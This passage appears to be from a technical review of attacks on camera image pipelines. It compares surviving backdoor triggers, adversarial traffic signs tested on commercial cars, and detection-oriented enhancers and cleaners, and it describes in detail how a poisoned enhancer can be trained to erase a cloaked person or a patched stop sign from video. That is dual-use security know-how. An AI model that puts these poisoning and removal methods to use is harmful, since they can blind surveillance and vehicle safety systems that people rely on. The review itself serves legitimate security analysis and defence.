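| Attack | How it hides the trigger | After compression | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Small changes to the image's frequencies | 30.6% | 89.3% |
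| WaNet | Slight warping | 72.3% | 93.9% |
| BppAttack | Coarser colour values | 42.3% | 87.2% |
| SAA | Tiny perturbations, with correct labels | 10.0% | 45.2% |
| Narcissus | Tiny perturbations, with correct labels | 17.3% | 50.3% |

Warping survived best, since it moves shapes instead of adding fine detail, but its success depended on the classifier. On another set of small photographs, WaNet's success rate after compression was 77.6% with one network and 16.7% with another. Two older attacks that used compression artefacts as the trigger also failed, with success rates of 23.2% and 27.1% on those photographs. They relied on a difference between compressed and uncompressed images, which disappears when every image is compressed.

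Li and colleagues restored the triggers with a standard feature of many codecs, which lets the sender store some regions of an image more accurately than others. They stored the region containing the trigger more accurately, and the victim's decoder needed no modification. Their second method varies the accuracy across the image so that the compression itself leaves a faint pattern, without a trigger being added beforehand. This worked in nearly 100% of cases on all three datasets when every triggered image had the same target label. With only 2% of the training images poisoned, it still worked in 98.9% of cases on the one dataset they tested at that level.

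When Li and colleagues compressed the files a second time, as JPEGs at the default quality, the success rate of the restored FTrojan attack fell from 89.3% to 17.9%. The second method still succeeded 88.9% or 95.7% of the time, depending on its pattern. Recompressing at low quality reduced its success rate to between 73% and 80%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 9 percentage points.

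In another test, Li and colleagues redesigned the Narcissus trigger for a particular codec. Its success rate rose from 23.5% to 67.5%, then dropped to 11.1% with a different codec. They caution that this result covers one trigger and one pair of codecs. But as with the ISPs, the attack gained a great deal from knowledge of the processing and lost that gain when the processing changed.

This accidental protection is real but hard for a defender to rely on. Engineers choose compression settings to save storage and bandwidth, and a later decision to raise image quality could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. The low success rates also come from attacks that were not planned with compression in mind. Codec specifications are public, so a careful attacker would plan for it. The experiments tested compressed training data with images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they do not show what happens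 to a trigger in live surveillance video.

### Adversarial signs and commercial cars

Production vehicles offer a stronger test of the sceptical view, since the attacker cannot choose the detection model or see how it works. Early evidence against that view came from *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which describes printed signs that consistently deceived a commercial in-car system under real driving conditions. It claims to be the first such demonstration.

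*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested attacks from earlier academic papers on four commercial vehicle models, in 30 test combinations. Some attacks hide a real sign from the car, while others make it recognise a sign that is not there. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

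The low average supports the sceptic, but it is of limited use to a driver. Cars of the same model presumably run much the same software, so an attack that always works on one may work on most of the others. The attackers also designed their patterns for academic detection models. Although the low average shows that such patterns seldom transfer to products, an attack tailored to one of these cars might still succeed.

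The researchers found a likely reason for some of the failures. Three of the four vehicle models had a sign memory, so the car retains a sign it has recognised even if later frames no longer show it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed throughout the approach. If a pattern hides the sign in 95% of frames, and the car has 20 independent chances to recognise it, the sign stays hidden only 36% of the time. Sign memory can also make false signs more dangerous. If the car accepts a false sign in just 5% of frames, it has a 64% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 independent frames, and it then retains the error.

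Each combination had only three runs, at 5 mph, on a rooftop in sunny weather. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases, so three failures do not rule out a dangerous attack on a particular car. The 28 ineffective combinations total 84 runs, which are better evidence that the average success rate is low. The low speed could bias the result either way. A car covers 20 metres in about 9 seconds at 5 mph but in 1.5 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gives the memory more chances to register a real sign, but it also greatly reduces the motion blur on the adversarial pattern.

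### Which limits apply to a compromised enhancer

None of these experiments involved a compromised enhancer. Phan and colleagues, the patch designers and the traffic-sign researchers all used inputs made to deceive an untampered recognition model, and Li and colleagues planted their triggers in classifiers. Whether a limit they found also applies to a compromised enhancer depends largely on where in the pipeline that limit occurs.

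Access is a greater obstacle for this attack than for a printed pattern, which anyone can carry past a camera. To compromise an enhancer, an attacker has to tamper with its training data, its weights or the software that delivers it. The probability of gaining this access may be very small, but the attacker needs it only once. If a manufacturer then installs the tampered model in every camera it sells, each later attack depends only on the remaining conditions. If the victim has bought one of these cameras, the attacker also doesn't have to guess which product the victim owns.

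A physical trigger can fail before it reaches the enhancer. The lens has to resolve it, the light has to be good enough, and any earlier processing has to leave it recognisable. Datta and Shadbolt did not test these conditions, because they inserted their triggers digitally. The results on compression are only a partial guide, since the triggers that failed were designed to be invisible. A coat or a bag has larger features, which compression tends to preserve. If the enhancer runs on a server that receives video from several makes of camera, the trigger also has to remain recognisable after processing by each camera's ISP.

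The stages after the enhancer offer much less protection against removal attacks than against adversarial patterns. An adversarial pattern has to reach the detector almost intact, so each stage may ruin it. A removal attack replaces the person with ordinary tarmac, and compressing or shrinking the image does not bring the person back. The attacker does not need to know the detector either, because a sufficiently thorough removal limits what any detector can find. An enhancer that only adds a faint pattern lacks these advantages, since the pattern has to survive the later stages and suit the detector, as a printed one does.

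An attacker who trains the enhancer also has less trouble learning how the camera processes images. Phan and colleagues had to build an imitation of a closed chip, but this attacker has the enhancer itself. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. Compression might remove an invisible trigger, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, though a person missing from the target picture would still be missing.

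Memory of recent detections limits both kinds of attack. As a car approaches a pedestrian carrying a trigger, the pedestrian and the trigger both look small in the image at first. If the detector can recognise the pedestrian from further away than the enhancer can recognise the trigger, a system that stores recent detections will have registered the pedestrian before the removal begins. The same could happen in the car park if the person steps into view with the trigger hidden behind a parked van. Memory would instead help an attack in which the enhancer inserts a false object, since a single convincing frame might be enough.

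## The view that image enhancement helps and protects detectors

Owners install enhancers because a detector that works well by day can miss people at night. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Image Restoration for Object Detection*, trace this to the training data. The usual image collections contain few or no images taken in bad weather or poor light, so accuracy drops in haze, rain and darkness. If the owner of the car park removes the enhancer to prevent an attack that may never happen, the detector may miss ordinary intruders every night. People who hold this view add that processing can protect a detector by destroying a hostile pattern before the image reaches it.

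### Detection in the dark

Much of the evidence on dark scenes comes from ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs annotated with 12 classes of object, including people, cars and bicycles. Some researchers enhance these images and train or fine-tune the detector on the result. Others run an off-the-shelf detector on the enhanced images without retraining it. Retraining lets the detector adjust to the enhancer, so a good score is little evidence of how well a detector would perform without that training. It also puts the enhancer's output into the training data, so if someone has compromised the enhancer, the retrained detector no longer counts as clean-trained.

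Four recent studies each used a different version of the YOLO detector. *AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv3 and appears to have trained it on ExDark in every comparison. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP-Driven Data Modeling* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned YOLOv5 on enhanced images, and *Towards Perfection* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained YOLOv7 from scratch on enhanced images. Only *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an off-the-shelf detector, a YOLOv8 model trained on everyday photographs. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 100. Test conditions differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

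| Detector | Training | Without enhancement | With enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | On ExDark | 76.5 | 75.7 to 77.1 with four separate enhancers, 82.1 with AMIEOD |
| YOLOv5 | Fine-tuned on enhanced ExDark images | – | 58.2 to 75.1 with 21 enhancers |
| YOLOv7 | From scratch on enhanced ExDark images | – | 79.3 to 81.3 with ten enhancers |
| YOLOv8 | Off the shelf | No score | Example pictures only |

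The YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 results include no score for unenhanced images, so they rank the enhancers without showing whether any of them helped. The choice of enhancer can matter a great deal. Of the 21 that Wang, Long and colleagues tested, 18 scored between 0.702 and 0.751 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the other three scored between 0.582 and 0.664. Rankings also vary between tests. An enhancer called Retinexformer came fourth from last in that test but third out of ten in the one by Cao and colleagues. Wang, Long and colleagues also claim that their own enhancer led by at least 0.11, but the two best scores in their table, 0.751 and 0.740, are only 0.011 apart.

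Huang and colleagues do give a baseline. The next table shows their results for YOLOv3 with four enhancers that other researchers developed separately. Higher precision means fewer false reports, and higher recall means fewer missed objects.

| Enhancer | Precision | Recall | mAP | Average precision for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 70.3 | 76.5 | 80.2 |
| KIND | 84.3 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
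| MBLLEN | 84.4 | 68.9 | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| Zero-DCE | 85.6 | 68.6 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| SCI | 84.2 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 79.3 |

The best of the four enhancers raised mAP by 0.6 points, and the worst lowered it by 0.8. For people, the change ranged from +0.3 to -0.9. Differences this small could be due to chance in training. All four enhancers raised precision, but three lowered recall. With Zero-DCE, a detector tested on 1,000 objects would make about 36 fewer false reports and miss about 17 more objects. That might help an operator troubled by false alarms, but it would be worse for someone trying to catch a single intruder. A lower confidence threshold might recover some of the missed objects.

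The gains may be small because this YOLOv3 had apparently already learned from dark photographs, and it reached 76.5 without an enhancer. An owner who can collect and label images taken at night could therefore train the detector on them instead of adding an enhancer, which would also leave an attacker one fewer component to compromise. But Sun and colleagues point out that detectors adapted to bad conditions tend to do worse on clear images, which is a problem for a camera that must work day and night.

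The evidence that enhancement helps off-the-shelf detectors is weaker. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on a random tenth of ExDark, about 740 images. They report more confident and better-placed detections of boats, people, backpacks and traffic lights, but they give only example pictures and no detection scores, so their results don't show how often enhancement fails. Pham's TaskGuard tests measured an unchanged detector's performance, and restoration sometimes made it worse, but those images were degraded artificially.

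Other results are more favourable. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) lists a gain from 34.9 to 37.9 for the detector Faster R-CNN on ExDark. For segmentation of dark driving scenes, it lists gains from 34.3 to 44.9 with one method and from 34.1 to 41.6 with another. It also notes that studies use different datasets, which makes a standard baseline hard to establish. *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025) reports an improvement of more than 13.2% in finding faces in the dark, but this result involved fine-tuning.

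### Why a clearer picture can be harder for a detector

A domain gap is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it later receives. Suppose the person's coat in the car park differs from the tarmac by 3 brightness levels, and the random noise is also about 3 levels. An enhancer that multiplies every value by 10 raises both to about 30 levels. A guard can then see the difference, but the image is noisier than most daylight photographs. If the enhancer then smooths the noise away, it may also remove the coat's folds and edges, leaving a flat shape. The guard can still recognise a person from the way the shape moves, but the detector works from one frame at a time and learned from photographs with ordinary noise and texture.

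Sun and colleagues suggest that restored images follow the statistics of the network that produced them, which differ from those of real photographs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, heat maps of the detector's internal responses showed more activity on irrelevant background after enhancement with SCI. Huang and colleagues think artefacts from the enhancement may be responsible. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the detector labelled a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after any of three enhancers had processed the image.

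Image-quality scores do not reveal this problem. Cao and colleagues measured PSNR for two enhancers, LIEDNet and QuadPrior, on three sets of paired photographs. LIEDNet led by 6.5 and 8.9 dB on two sets, where even the smaller lead corresponds to less than a quarter of QuadPrior's mean squared error, and the two were almost level on the third. But on ExDark, with YOLOv7 trained on each enhancer's output, LIEDNet scored 80.5 and QuadPrior 80.6. The comparison is loose because the PSNR and detection figures come from different photographs, but it fits an observation in *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* that supervised enhancers with good quality scores do not do well in detection.

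A similar mismatch can occur inside an enhancer. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues designed a network that first produces a rough picture, then extracts edges and a simulated infrared view from it to guide the finer details. When they took the guide from the clear reference photograph instead, PSNR fell from 26.4 to 19.1 dB. They attribute the drop to a mismatch, because the network had learned to work with the imperfect guide.

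### Restoration trained for a fixed detector

In 2022 Sun and colleagues started from reports that restoration often failed to improve detection and sometimes made it worse. Few earlier studies of restoration had measured its effect on detectors. Their solution changes what the enhancer learns to produce and leaves the detector unchanged.

Let x be a degraded image, c the clear photograph of the same scene, and t the correct list of objects. As before, G is the enhancer and D the detector. Even on c, the detector may make mistakes. The first step is therefore to find

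c* = the image closest to c for which D(c*) = t

and the second is to train G so that |G(x) − c*| becomes small. The enhancer learns to reproduce a slightly altered photograph that the detector handles correctly.

Sun and colleagues find c* using the same calculation that attackers use to create an adversarial perturbation, except that each small step reduces the detector's error instead of increasing it. A limit on the total change keeps it invisible.

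They could have trained G on picture quality and detection at the same time, with a weight to balance the two, but they argue that this weight is hard to choose. The two goals can also require different changes to the picture, so that a compromise satisfies neither.

The researchers trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on clear photographs and then froze the weights. They trained the enhancers on simulated haze and darkness, and their real-world test images were 4,322 hazy and 2,563 dark photographs. They report that four existing enhancers helped the detectors more after this additional training than after conventional training, and that the restored images stayed close to the sharp originals.

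This is much better evidence for the third view than a test with a retrained detector, because D is trained on clean data and never changes. But the method requires full access to the detector, and an enhancer tuned to one detector might not help another, since adversarial patterns also often fail to transfer between detectors. If invisible changes to the training targets can guide a detector to the right answer, someone who controls those targets could also guide it to a wrong one.

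### Enhancers and detectors trained together

Later systems often train the enhancer and the detector together, using detection errors to adjust both. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the enhancer SCI gave an mAP of 76.6 when trained separately and 77.4 when trained with YOLOv3. Six other jointly trained systems scored between 77.3 and 79.7.

Their own system, AMIEOD, reached 82.1. It builds on the observation that no single enhancement suits every scene, so it uses four versions of each dark image, the original and three enhanced ones. The first enhanced version comes from a fixed copy of SCI, the second from a copy that continues to learn, and the third from adjustable filters whose settings a small network chooses for each image.

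During training, the detector processes all four, and the program compares each result with the correct labels. Suppose the errors are 2.1 for the original and 1.6, 1.9 and 1.4 for the enhanced versions. The last version then becomes the target for the others. The training loss is

loss = 0.8 · (average difference from the best version) + 0.2 · (average detection error)

The first part pulls the other enhancers' output towards the output that worked best for the detector, and the second trains the enhancers and the detector to reduce detection errors. In a second stage, Huang and colleagues hold all of these networks fixed and train a selector to predict, from a small copy of the dark image, which of the four versions will give the lowest error. In use, only the chosen version goes to the detector.

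The gain depends heavily on the detector. AMIEOD added 5.6 points for YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, but 2.7 for YOLOv5, 0.5 for YOLOv7 and 1.5 for YOLOv9. On three other datasets, it improved YOLOv3 by 0.7 to 1.4 points. One of these, M3FD, contains mostly low-light scenes with six classes of object, such as people, cars and trucks. The other four methods in the comparison all lowered the score on M3FD, SCI by 1.5 points.

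These figures depend on imperfect labels. AMIEOD found some objects in ExDark that annotators had missed, and the scoring counted those detections as false alarms. The M3FD labels include pedestrians who stand out in infrared images but are barely visible in ordinary ones, and the detector received only the ordinary images.

AMIEOD shows that enhancement designed for detection can help detectors considerably more than enhancement designed for human viewers. But its detector is trained together with the enhancers, so the result does not show how a detector trained on clean images would perform on their output.

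### Cleaning hostile patterns out of an image

The security argument for preprocessing is that it can remove adversarial perturbations from an image without changing the detector. Adversarial training, an established defence, instead adds attacked images to the detector's training set. According to *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021), this can take 3 to 30 times as long as normal training, has to be repeated for each model, and works poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. Earlier preprocessing defences used JPEG compression, random changes to the image, or networks trained to remove the perturbation.

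Every ordinary photograph begins as raw sensor data. Zhang, Dong and Heide use a network, F, to convert the suspect image back into an estimate of that data, and then process it again. They trained F on pairs of finished images and their actual raw readings. They also trained it to recover the same readings after they added random noise to the finished image, which teaches it to ignore small disturbances.

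Two processors then turn the estimated readings back into colour images. One is a neural network N that imitates an ISP. It works at five scales, so that overall brightness and colour can guide the finer details. The other, S, is a conventional ISP made of ordinary software steps. The cleaned image is a weighted average of the two results:

cleaned image = w · N(F(x)) + (1 − w) · S(F(x))

where w lies between 0 and 1. If N gives a pixel the value 100, S gives it 110 and w is 0.5, the result is 105.

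A digital perturbation consists of precise differences between pixels in the finished image. Raw data has only one colour value at each sensor site, along with the noise and blur of a real sensor and lens. F learned to produce such data, so it is likely to lose patterns that no camera would have recorded. The second round of processing then estimates the missing colours again. The method requires no examples of attacks or knowledge of the detector.

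Zhang, Dong and Heide tested the method on classification, segmentation and object detection, using large datasets including COCO, a standard collection for training and testing detectors. They report that it significantly outperformed existing defences on these tasks and did not need to be retrained for each one.

The method should help less against a pattern printed on a shirt, because the camera recorded that pattern and an accurate reconstruction of the raw data ought to include it. Reprocessing may still blur fine details in the print, as ordinary ISPs do, but the large coloured shapes in many printed patches would probably survive. A cleaner also processes every harmless image, so it can create the same domain gap as any other enhancer.

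### Attackers who know about the cleaner

If the attacker does not know about the cleaner C, a test shows only how well C disrupts perturbations designed for the detector alone. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how C works and takes it into account, searching for a small change δ to the image x that makes the detector's output, D(C(x + δ)), wrong even after cleaning.

Zhang, Dong and Heide anticipated part of this problem. F and N are neural networks, so an attacker with their weights could use calculus to calculate how each pixel affects their output. The researchers added S because calculus does not work directly on its software steps. This makes the attack harder to compute, but a successful perturbation may still exist.

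Attackers also have ways around the obstacle. The route through N remains open whenever w is greater than zero. Phan and colleagues, including Heide, who also worked on this defence, had already attacked a closed hardware ISP using a neural network that imitated it. An attacker could try to imitate S in the same way, and a known sequence of software steps should be no harder to copy than a closed chip. Zhang, Dong and Heide acknowledge that no defence resists all existing attacks. Adaptive tests that report detection rates are needed to measure how much protection remains for a detector.

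Even a cleaner that fails such a test can be useful against less capable attackers, because the attack must also work after cleaning. If a printed pattern would work 40% of the time without cleaning, and still works after cleaning in half of those cases, its success rate falls to 20%. An attacker who tests patterns on the same cleaner beforehand can recover much of that loss, as can one who tests them with the same camera.

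### When the cleaner is the compromised part

All of this protection depends on no one having tampered with the cleaner, because the composition argument applies to cleaners as it does to any other enhancer. In the raw-data method, F and N are both trained networks, and someone has to supply their training data and weights. Adding them to a camera reduces its exposure to one kind of attack but gives an attacker two more models to compromise.

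A separate, uncompromised cleaner offers little help when a compromised enhancer removes a person from the image. If the cleaner runs after the enhancer, it receives an image that shows only tarmac where the person was. Cleaners make images resemble natural photographs, and this one already does. If the cleaner runs first, it might disrupt a faint trigger but, like compression, would probably preserve a trigger such as a coat or a bag. The cleaner is more useful if the enhancer leaves the person in the image and adds only a faint adversarial pattern, because this resembles the perturbations the cleaner can remove.

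Several enhancers don't solve the problem either if the system uses only one at a time. AMIEOD's selector chooses a version based on a small copy of the input, without comparing the objects in the finished versions. If the chosen enhancer erases a person, the detector never receives the versions that still show them.

Average accuracy would not reveal the attack either. Suppose people appear in 10,000 frames a month, and an enhancer raises the share in which the detector finds them from 70% to 75%, a gain of 500 frames. If the same enhancer erases an intruder from 50 frames as they walk through the car park, no alarm goes off. The detector loses only about 38 detections, which still leaves a net gain of about 460 for the month.

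## Can a compromised enhancer remove or alter objects convincingly?

Zhu and colleagues built several enhancers that erase one intruder while leaving everything else intact, and presented them in *Neural Invisibility Cloak* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. In their main test, a person walked past a camera in a patterned cloak that triggered the erasure. An untampered detector found the person in 95% of frames without the attack and in none with the most effective version of it.

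We should expect this outcome from the composition argument once the removal is good enough. The argument doesn't establish how good it has to be, or how often it would be that good outside a laboratory. Users also need to know whether a compromised enhancer still does its ordinary job, because if it does, good pictures are no evidence that it is safe.

### Why removal is harder than masking

Zhu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, training a denoiser to paint a fixed picture wherever a trigger appeared. The denoiser could add a stop sign that was not there or hide a real one under large squares. The squares would defeat a detector, but a guard would notice them at once.

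Masking is easy to learn because the right output is always the same. In a removal attack, the right output depends on the scene, and might be tarmac in one frame and a car door in the next. The attacker does not know the background when training the enhancer. The enhancer cannot recover it from the image either, because the person's body hides it, so the enhancer has to infer it from the surroundings.

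Photo-editing software solves a similar problem, called inpainting, using a mask that marks the unwanted object. A camera's enhancer has no mask input, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not change the code that runs it. So one network has to locate the cloak and its edges, generate a background to replace it, and denoise the rest of the frame in a single pass.

The network's design also limits how convincingly it can remove an object. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on input pixels within a certain distance. If that distance were 50 pixels and a person being removed were 300 pixels wide, the network would have to fill in the middle of the body without any information about the background. Transformers, a newer type of network, can combine information from more distant parts of an image.

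### How the enhancer learns to fill the gap

To plant the backdoor, the attacker pastes a photograph of the cloaked person into the noisy image of an ordinary training pair and leaves the clear image unchanged, with nobody in it. The network learns to replace the cloak with whatever the clear image shows there, so the cloak serves as the mask. Because the attacker uses many backgrounds, the network cannot memorise one and has to rely on the pixels around the cloak.

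Let *m* be 1 for pixels that the cloak covers and 0 for the rest. The reconstruction loss then splits into two parts:

|f(x) − y| = |f(x) − y| · m + |f(x) − y| · (1 − m)

The part with *m* measures the error in the invented background, and the part with 1 − *m* measures the error in ordinary denoising. An attacker who controls training can weight the two differently.

This loss alone produces blurred fills. Suppose a white line of brightness 200 lies on tarmac of brightness 60 behind the person, and could equally well be in any of five positions. A network that minimises the squared error will output the average, 88, at all five positions, which looks like a smear. One that minimises the absolute error will output 60 everywhere, so the line disappears and the surface looks too smooth. Zhu and colleagues found that a viewer could still notice such fills.

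They therefore added a second network, the discriminator, which examines small patches of the output and judges whether each is real or invented. The enhancer's loss rises whenever the discriminator identifies an invented patch. Blurred patches are easy to identify, so the enhancer learns to produce sharp ones. Zhu and colleagues call this generative training. It is a form of adversarial training in the sense that the two networks compete, and has nothing to do with the defence of the same name. The full loss is

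loss = error outside the cloak + a · error under the cloak + b · feature difference + c · discriminator penalty

where a, b and c are weights. The feature difference compares the internal responses of a pretrained network to the fill and to the real background.

In the example with the white line, a sharp line in the wrong position has a total absolute error of 280, because two positions are each wrong by 140. Leaving the line out gives an error of 140. The sharp version is less accurate but looks more like a car park, and a removal attack only needs a background that nobody questions.

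### Image quality after tampering

Zhu and colleagues compromised eight models, using a convolutional network (U-Net) and a transformer (Restormer) for each of four tasks. Three of the tasks were removing noise, rain and haze. In the fourth, the network replaced the entire ISP and worked from raw data. The photographs of the cloak showed a person standing still 5, 10 or 15 metres away. They tested the networks on photographs and backgrounds that were not in the training data.

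The table gives PSNR in decibels. The first two columns of results are for ordinary images, and the last compares the filled area with the real background.

| Task | Network | Untampered | Compromised | Filled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | U-Net | 33.4 | 32.7 | 17.4 |
| Denoising | Restormer | 33.8 | 33.4 | 18.4 |
| Rain removal | U-Net | 31.2 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| Rain removal | Restormer | 33.3 | 33.8 | 18.1 |
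| Haze removal | U-Net | 27.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Haze removal | Restormer | 29.7 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| Entire ISP | U-Net | 20.6 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Entire ISP | Restormer | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.8 |

On ordinary images, the average score fell from 28.8 to 28.2 dB. The largest loss was 1.7 dB, less than half the worst loss in Datta and Shadbolt's experiments, and two of the models improved slightly. The compromised Restormers also scored almost 1 dB higher on average than the untampered U-Nets. A dishonest supplier could therefore hide the loss of quality from the backdoor by using a better network, and a customer who compared products on picture quality might choose the compromised one.

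The filled areas averaged 17.3 dB, a typical error of about 35 brightness levels out of 255, which is poor by the standards of denoising. The score was similar for all four tasks, although their ordinary scores differed by more than 10 dB. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor task is equally hard for all four because the cloak always hides the background.

They also compared the denoisers with dedicated inpainting programs, which were given accurate masks and noise-free images. The comparison used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of two large sets of pictures differ, so lower is better. The compromised Restormer scored 0.67 with generative training and 1.49 without it. Two neural inpainting programs scored 0.62 and 0.41, but they have roughly ten times as many parameters. The compromised network has the same structure as the original and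 does the same amount of computation, so the camera would not slow down and reveal the attack.

### A walking person in 960 frames

A network trained on pasted photographs might learn to recognise the edges of the pasting and fail on a real cloak. Zhu and colleagues therefore filmed 15 clips of a person moving in the cloak, so that the fabric folded unpredictably. They took training material from 13 clips and kept two for testing, in which the person appears in 960 frames. The enhancers were denoisers, and the detector was YOLO11X, which they describe as state of the art.

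The PSNR and LPIPS figures cover only the area of the cloak and compare it with the empty background. The frame counts follow from the detection rates.

| Enhancer | Generative training | PSNR | LPIPS | Detection rate | Frames with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, cloak visible | – | 6.2 | 0.716 | 95.0% | 912 |
| U-Net | No | 18.3 | 0.559 | 0.5% | about 5 |
| U-Net | Yes | 17.7 | 0.495 | 0.0% | 0 |
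| Restormer | No | 18.7 | 0.532 | 1.7% | about 16 |
| Restormer | Yes | 17.6 | 0.456 | 0.0% | 0 |

Without generative training, the compromised Restormer hid the person in 98.3% of the 960 frames. The detector still found the person in the other 16 or so, which would have set off any alarm that needs only one detection. If those frames were scattered at random, the chance of setting off an alarm that needs three detections in a row would be less than 1%. But in the failure that Zhu and colleagues illustrate, which came from the U-Net, the detector recognised the blurred outline of an upper body. An outline like that would probably last for several frames while the person held the same posture, and would set off the stricter alarm too.

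Generative training removed these last detections, even though it lowered PSNR for both networks. Of the four enhancers, the one with the highest PSNR failed against the detector most often, so a developer who tuned the attack by pixel error alone would have picked the least effective version.

Zero detections in 960 frames is weaker evidence than the number of frames suggests, because the frames come from just two clips and are not independent. Even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a person in view for 250 frames would set off an alarm that triggers on a single detection about half the time. If each clip counts as one attempt, the attack succeeded both times, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

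Testing only one detector is less of a limitation here than it would be for a printed pattern. Zhu and colleagues trained the enhancers without YOLO11X or any other detector, so the fill was not fitted to one model's weaknesses. Other detectors would probably miss the person too, although a lower confidence threshold might bring back some detections.

The choice of task is a more serious limit. The video tests used additive Gaussian noise, a standard benchmark in which the random variation is equally strong at every brightness. Real noise in a dark car park varies with brightness, and demosaicing and compression spread it across neighbouring pixels. The models for rain, haze and raw data were tested only on pasted photographs of a stationary person. Nobody has shown that the attack works at night on a surveillance camera with its full chain of processing, though an attacker with access to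 such a camera could train for those conditions.

The attack sometimes failed even under the test conditions. On average, the enhancers replaced more than 96% of the cloak's pixels, but the remaining pixels tended to cluster. One failure occurred when the inside of the cloak showed. The attack mostly worked when something partly hid the person or when the indoor lighting changed, but if only part of a leg was visible, the enhancer left it in the picture. Anyone who walks into view from the side is partly visible in this way at first, although a piece of leg may not be enough to trigger a person detector. Zhu and colleagues also show cases where the person's shadow or reflection remained.

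They have published their code and data, but no independent replication appears to exist yet.

### Whether people notice

Zhu and colleagues also asked 89 people to look for the missing person. Each respondent saw ten grids of nine pictures and marked every picture that contained someone. Of the 90 pictures, 36 came from the attack, 28 showed the person in the cloak, 11 showed someone in ordinary clothes, and 15 were empty. Respondents found the visible cloaked person 91.5% of the time, but the removed person only 26.8%.

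The respondents' 26.8% is much better for the defender than YOLO11X's 0%, but some of it could be guesses, so we also need to know how often they marked the empty pictures. If they did so 5% of the time, the difference of about 22 percentage points would put a lower bound of 0.22 on the total variation distance between pictures with a removed person and comparable empty ones. The bound on detection applies to any observer, human or machine. If people can tell the two kinds of picture apart more often than chance, the enhancer has not removed all the evidence, and a detector trained to look for such traces could in principle do better than YOLO11X.

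In a second task, respondents saw ten attack pictures and were told that each contained an invisible person. They rated how hard the person was to find, from 1 (immediately detectable) to 5 (undetectable). More than 80% of respondents gave a score of 3 or higher. A score of 3 still means the person was detectable with some effort, so this is weaker evidence for the attack than it may seem.

A guard might do better or worse than the study's respondents, who knew they were looking for people and saw only still pictures. A guard with 20 screens may never look at the right one, but a small smudge is easier to notice when it moves across a car park on video than in a photograph.

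### An attacker who supplies only the data

In the experiments described so far, the attacker trained the enhancer. Such an attacker could be a dishonest vendor or an employee who runs the training, but not someone who only contributes photographs to a public collection. Zhu and colleagues tested this weaker attacker separately, with poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

Such an attacker cannot add a discriminator, because the victim chooses the loss. If the victim uses an ordinary pixel loss, the fill comes out blurred. Zhu and colleagues get round this by having the attacker first train a separate enhancer with generative training, then paste its sharp fills into the clear images of the poisoned pairs. In the example with the white line, the attacker's enhancer has chosen one position for the line, so the victim's network can learn to copy it instead of averaging over five possibilities.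 Zhu and colleagues call the general technique knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the output of another.

The networks learned to recognise the cloak even at low poisoning rates, but the fills improved as the rate rose. At 1% and 2%, the fills were imperfect, and the detection rate did not fall steadily with more poisoning. At 5% and 10%, the distilled fills significantly lowered detection rates compared with unmodified clear images. The change again slightly lowered PSNR and improved LPIPS.

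The danger therefore depends partly on how the victim gathers data. Someone who supplies 5% of a training set is a large contributor for a company with thousands of its own image pairs, but an ordinary one for a project that collects pictures from the internet. In the case that worked, Datta and Shadbolt had to alter 15.15% of their training set, and they obtained a patch of noise. In the simpler version of the newer attack, the clear image in each poisoned pair is a genuine photograph. Someone who checked only the clear images would find nothing wrong, but anyone who compared the two images in a pair would see that a person was missing from one of them.

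### A patch that removes a stop sign

A cloak has to cover most of what the attacker wants to hide, so it would be conspicuous on a road sign. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a variant in which a small coloured patch makes the enhancer remove the whole sign. In training, the patch covered between 0.6% and 10% of the sign's area.

Removing a stop sign is harder to learn because the patch covers only part of the sign. The enhancer has to recognise stop signs of different ages and styles but remove only those with the patch. The attacker teaches this difference with extra training pairs in which a sign without a patch appears in both the noisy and clear images. In digital tests, 95.9% to 99.6% of the sign's pixels changed as if the enhancer had removed them when the patch was present, compared with 0.6% to 3.9% when it was absent.

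For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues printed the patch and 20 pictures of stop signs on ordinary paper, then placed the patch by hand in three positions.

| Position of the patch | Sign removed completely | Removed in part | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the sign | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner of the sign | 14 of 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Outside the sign | 9 of 20 | 3 | 8 |

The enhancers were trained only with the patch in the centre, so any success at the other positions went beyond what the attacker had trained for. The figures are rough because there were only 20 trials per position. A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 97%, and 9 out of 20 with a rate of about 23% to 68%. In a digital test with the patch in the corners, Restormer replaced 60% to 80% of the sign and U-Net less than 20%, probably because a transformer can connect the patch to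 more distant parts of the sign.

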